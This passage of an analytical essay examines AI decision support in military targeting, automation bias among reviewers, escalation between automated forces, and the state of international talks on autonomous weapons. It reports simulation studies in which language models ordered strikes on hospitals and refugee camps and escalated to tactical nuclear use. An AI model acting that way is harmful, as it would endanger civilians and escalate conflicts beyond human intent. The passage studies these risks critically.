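The figures for aversion are much less convincing. The advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. The 229 supposed rejections would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and the cadet kept it.

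Training may not be the only reason the cadets did better. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. The analysis adjusts for this, but it can't fully separate military training from the other differences between the groups. The cadets also took the test three years later, when more people were familiar with AI.

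The test took about 12 minutes, so it did not show how people perform when they are tired or have already reviewed hundreds of targets. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, far more than a military would accept from a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate. Reviewers might therefore become less alert as targeting software improves.

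If a system recommends 1,000 targets a day and 100 are wrong, even reviewers who accept 8.3 per cent of its mistakes, as the cadets did, will approve about eight wrong targets a day.

### When the recommendation itself is unlawful

A language model may also recommend a target that it correctly identifies as civilian. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three models in 30 simulated crises each. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous countries for 14 turns and could choose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

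Meta's Llama 3.1 ordered at least one civilian strike in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third and Google's Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent. These percentages overstate how common the strikes were, because a full simulation allows 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3). Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions, and Gemini averaged 0.9, under 0.4 per cent. But at an error rate of 1.4 per cent, 10,000 recommendations a day would still include 140 unlawful ones.

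These models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall did not test how people would play the same crises. A reviewer would notice an order to bomb a refugee camp even in 20 seconds, but would find it much harder to notice that the database listed a school as a military site, as in Minab.

### Why cyber approvers were not flooded

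Officials could argue over one cyber operation for weeks partly because shortages of skilled staff and of access to target systems limited how many they had to review. US Cyber Command carried out about 22 missions a day in 2025, including defensive ones, while American forces in Iran struck about 15 times as many targets a day.

An air force does not need such access to bomb a building, but it does need to know what is inside. Finding that out used to take large numbers of skilled analysts. Decision-support systems now do much of the analysts' work, so the supply of analysts is becoming less of a limit on how many targets an air force can identify.

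The supply of bombs and aircraft still limits how many targets an army can strike. One of +972's sources said Israel stopped its mass bombing of suspected junior militants after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But a shortage of bombs doesn't limit how many recommendations reach a reviewer.

### Whether software can give people more time to think

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that software can free people to concentrate on judgement. Suppose the 20 reviewers handle 100 targets a day and spend two hours per target collecting and comparing reports, which leaves 24 minutes to consider whether each strike is lawful and worthwhile. If software does the collecting and comparing, they have 144 minutes for that question. But if commanders respond by raising the number of targets to 1,000 a day, the reviewers have about 14 minutes for each, which is less than the 24 they had without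 the software.

Software may also reduce the role of revenge in targeting. One of the officers who criticised Lavender said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Designers could also add warnings about nearby schools and hospitals, although Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", under which people would set the aims and limits in advance and let machines act within them. People would then make fewer decisions and could make each one carefully. But a bad rule would produce thousands of bad strikes, as Lavender's threshold may have done if the officers' account is accurate.

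The best evidence that targeting software gives people more time for judgement would be records, from before and after its introduction, of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected. Independent investigators would also need to compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets with and without the software. The little evidence available is not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no sign that AI had reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the kind of strikes.

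A military could test its reviewers in peacetime by adding 100 files it knows to be wrong to a practice list and counting how many they catch with 14 minutes per target and with 86 seconds. Commanders could use the results to decide how many targets to send reviewers each day.

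## Opposing automated forces: escalation and deliberate delays

When two automated forces face each other, each reacts to the other, so the outcome depends on both sets of rules. A military can test its own rules thoroughly, but it can't test how they interact with the enemy's, because those are secret.

### How sensible rules can escalate

Suppose ten drones from one country cross a disputed border. The other country's force answers any incursion by sending back r times as many drones, and the first country's force follows the same rule. After n answers, the latest incursion contains

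10 × rⁿ

drones.

| Answers so far | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 76 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 62 | 577 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 383 | 33,253 |

The ratio r works like the gain in Healey and Singh's account of escalation. When r is below 1, the exchange dies out, and when r is above 1, the exchange grows until one side runs out of drones or somebody stops it.

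Neither side has to be aggressive for r to exceed 1. If both sides try to match the incursion exactly but their sensors overcount the drones by 20 per cent, r is 1.2. A commander who adds 20 per cent as a safety margin also produces an r of 1.2.

The two sides may also follow different rules. If one answers each action at a times its size and the other at b times, every pair of answers multiplies the size of the exchange by a × b. If a cautious government answers at 0.8 times and its rival at 1.5 times, the exchange grows by 20 per cent with each pair. The government would have to answer at less than two-thirds of the size of its rival's actions to make the exchange shrink.

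In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove up each other's prices on Amazon for a book about flies. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper, while the other kept its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first's if a customer ordered one. Together the two rules raised the prices by about 27 per cent a day, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody corrected it. At that rate a $100 book would take 52 days to reach that price, so both sellers probably had weeks to notice.

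Speed determines how many times the two sides can answer each other before people intervene. With r at 1.5, leaders have ten days before an incursion reaches 577 drones if there is one answer a day, but only a minute if there is one every six seconds. Slowing the answers down doesn't change r, so a delay helps only if people use it to change the rules or stop the exchange.

### The flash crash

The best-documented case of fast programs making each other's behaviour worse comes from the stock market. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American investment firm started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the two federal regulators that investigated, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

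High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for anyone to deliberate about a market, so the pause seems to have worked by interrupting the selling long enough for buyers to return.

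Trading in individual shares was disorderly for longer, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of shortly before, a remedy that isn't available after a missile strike.

Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A later system keeps prices within a band and pauses trading if they stay at its edge for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015 it produced 1,278 pauses. These made some funds harder to price, because traders could not see what the shares in those funds were worth.

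A pause can also hasten the event it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities suspended it. Commanders who expect a pause to take away their chance to fire would have a similar reason to hurry.

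The comparison with war is weakest on enforcement. An exchange can halt all traders at once, so each loses little by stopping. No comparable authority can halt opposing armies, so the side that pauses first may lose forces to the side that doesn't.

### Wargames and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame of a conflict between automated forces. It was run by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia, and players could set how much their forces decided without them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the settings to show resolve, so taking people out of the loop became a threat in itself. This was a single game with imaginary weapons, so it shows how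 such escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

Researchers can run many more games if language models play the countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over a whole simulation.

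Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added instructions of under 50 words. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

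| Setting | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to plan how to avoid unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

In the original setting, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across ten simulations of eight countries. With the de-escalation instruction, they took none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8 per cent.

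Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The experiment supports this less than it first appears to, because all eight countries ran on the same model with the same 50-word instruction. In terms of the drone example, the researchers lowered both a and b, but a real government controls only its own value. The instruction also slowed the escalation without ending it, with an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. Nobody measured whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. This matters because a general would probably remove the instruction if it avoided escalation by giving up territory.

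Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and found that some escalated much more readily than others, according to Elbaum and Panter. The models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, so a government that buys a cautious model still doesn't know what b is.

Newer and much more capable models were no less prone to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew. Threats provoked a harsher response more often than they won concessions.

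GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in the games without a time limit but escalated sharply as the deadline approached in the games that had one. This suggests that time pressure can change what software chooses, even though software doesn't need time to think as people do. The games had no real stakes, and the models had only the information in the scenario. Even so, these results, together with Drinkall's finding that models in simulated crises sometimes order strikes on civilians, are a good reason not to let a language model choose a country's response by itself.

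### Why machines might lower the risk

No pilot dies when a drone is shot down, so the government that lost it has no death to avenge. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump told reporters that it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames with military officers and other security professionals, teams retaliated less harshly for a downed drone than for a downed aircraft with a crew. In the example above, uncrewed forces would lower r.

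But governments may also take more chances with drones, which would increase the number of incidents that could escalate. Drones are also less useful for showing commitment. Wong and colleagues concluded from the RAND game that forces with crews may deter better, presumably because killing a crew is much more serious than destroying a drone.

Machines could also be more predictable than frightened people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention the hope that advanced AI would misjudge rivals less often, because emotion would distort its reasoning less. AI might also help countries monitor arms control agreements and make promises they can't easily break. But they note that it may miss things people grasp intuitively, inherit its designers' biases or be deceived by an adversary. They cite Payne's argument that software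 built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Predictable behavior calms a crisis only if the other side can predict it. A rival captain who knew for certain that a patrol boat would never fire first could relax. But an attacker could use the same knowledge to judge exactly how close to come, so militaries have good reason to keep their rules for opening fire secret.

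The more persuasive point is that software is easy to restrain. A commander who wants a thousand nervous sentries to hold their fire has to reach and convince each of them, but one update can give a thousand drones a new value of r. Someone still has to decide to send that update during the exchange, and the drones have to be able to receive it.

### Delays that militaries could build in

Most of the delay in cyber conflict came from the difficulty of the work, so nobody had to design it. Automated forces in the physical world may need deliberate delays, which would have to stay in place even when speed seems most valuable.

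A limit on area and duration stops a weapon from continuing an exchange after the situation has changed. Directive 3000.09 already requires something like this of American weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an international draft, would have had states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. If each force in the drone example could respond only three times before a person renewed its permission, then with r at 1.5 the exchange would stop at 114 drones instead of growing into the thousands.

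Other countries can check such a limit only if it is physical. Inspectors can estimate a drone's range from its battery, but the owner may remove a limit written in software an hour after they leave. The owner will be more tempted to do so if the enemy discovers the limit and waits for the drones to shut down.

Requiring human approval to cross a border would work like a lock. The weapon could patrol its own side autonomously but would need a signal from a person to cross. Nuclear forces have long used such locks. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) describes the permissive action link, which keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, and allows only a few attempts. The link is meant to delay unauthorised use, since someone with enough time might bypass it.

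Narang argues that every nuclear state gives up this kind of control at some point, some earlier than others. China seems to wait until very late in a war, possibly until after a nuclear strike. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a crisis, because it can't be sure its communications would survive Indian attacks. Its leaders would rather risk an unauthorised launch than find their weapons no longer work when they need them. The same fear led some vulnerable teams in the nuclear wargame to delegate authority.

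Drones would face this problem much sooner than nuclear weapons, because jamming is routine. If the enemy can block the approval signal, the owner will want to send it before the fighting starts, so the lock will already be open when it is needed. Foreign observers could see the drones stop at a border in exercises, but in a crisis they couldn't tell whether someone had already unlocked them.

Automated forces could pause after unexpected contact, much as stock exchanges halt trading after sharp price moves. For example, an uncrewed boat that came across a foreign ship would hold its position and call a person. A pause is impractical for a ship with 4.4 seconds to stop a supersonic missile, but the ship could shoot down the missile automatically and still leave people to decide whether to attack the launcher. Defenders of computer networks make a similar distinction when they let software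 block an attack but not strike back.

Rivals could partly check each other's pauses by comparing records of real encounters, but provoking an encounter to test for a pause would be dangerous. Pausing also lets an opponent shoot first. The loss is small if only a cheap boat is at risk, so militaries are most likely to keep pauses on patrols, where losing the boat matters less than starting a war.

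Hotlines let leaders find out whether an incident was intended. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after a long message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. A hotline is easy to verify because operators can send test messages every hour. It doesn't slow the weapons, so it is useful only if something else delays them for at least as long as a telephone call takes. Governments also sometimes refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A leader may refuse a call to show anger or to gain time to find out what happened.

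Agreed signals could help opposing forces when they meet, without a call between their governments. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals for ships in close contact, and promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. For example, an uncrewed ship might broadcast that it is withdrawing, and other ships' software could treat it as less of a threat.

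Each navy can compare a signal with what the ship does next, so a false signal is fairly easy to detect afterwards, but that may be too late. A navy could win a battle by falsely signalling a withdrawal, even though nobody would trust the signal again. The American and Soviet navies kept their agreement going partly because they met every year to discuss incidents and expected their ships to keep encountering each other at sea. Two countries on the brink of war have much less reason to keep a signal trustworthy for later use.

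### What governments have agreed

The clearest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. The 2024 promise is narrower because it doesn't cover the actions that inform the decision. Under it, a president could rely on software for both the warning that missiles are on their way and the recommended response, and still formally be in control.

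Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep such promises. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. No foreign inspector checks these promises, and a country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have a strong motive to break them secretly.

For other weapons, governments negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the elements require control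 and human judgement to ensure that such weapons are used lawfully, and include measures to reduce risk.

Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made major last-minute changes and gotten important paragraphs deleted. The limits in the December 2025 draft are therefore better evidence of what negotiators discussed than of what governments accepted. Russia opposed any new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the wording does not require constant direct human control.

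The December draft covers weapons that identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the criteria. Like the Pentagon's definition, it would leave out decision-support software such as Maven. It regulates each country's weapons separately and has no provision for pauses, signals or calls between governments when two automated forces meet. Even if both militaries complied fully, a and b would stay wherever the militaries had set them.

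Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier. During the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

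The UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so a single country can block all the others. They ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment that it will be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

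Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

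Burnham worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the proposal does not mention weapons. Its first aim would still apply to weapons if governments chose to use it that way. But the proposal doesn't specify how much time a person needs to step in, and even the operator of a Phalanx gun can step in after the first burst. The G20 includes the United States, Russia and China, and any of the three could weaken the compact, as they could the weapons talks.

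The same announcement describes a recent cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham responded by ordering an investigation and two reviews.
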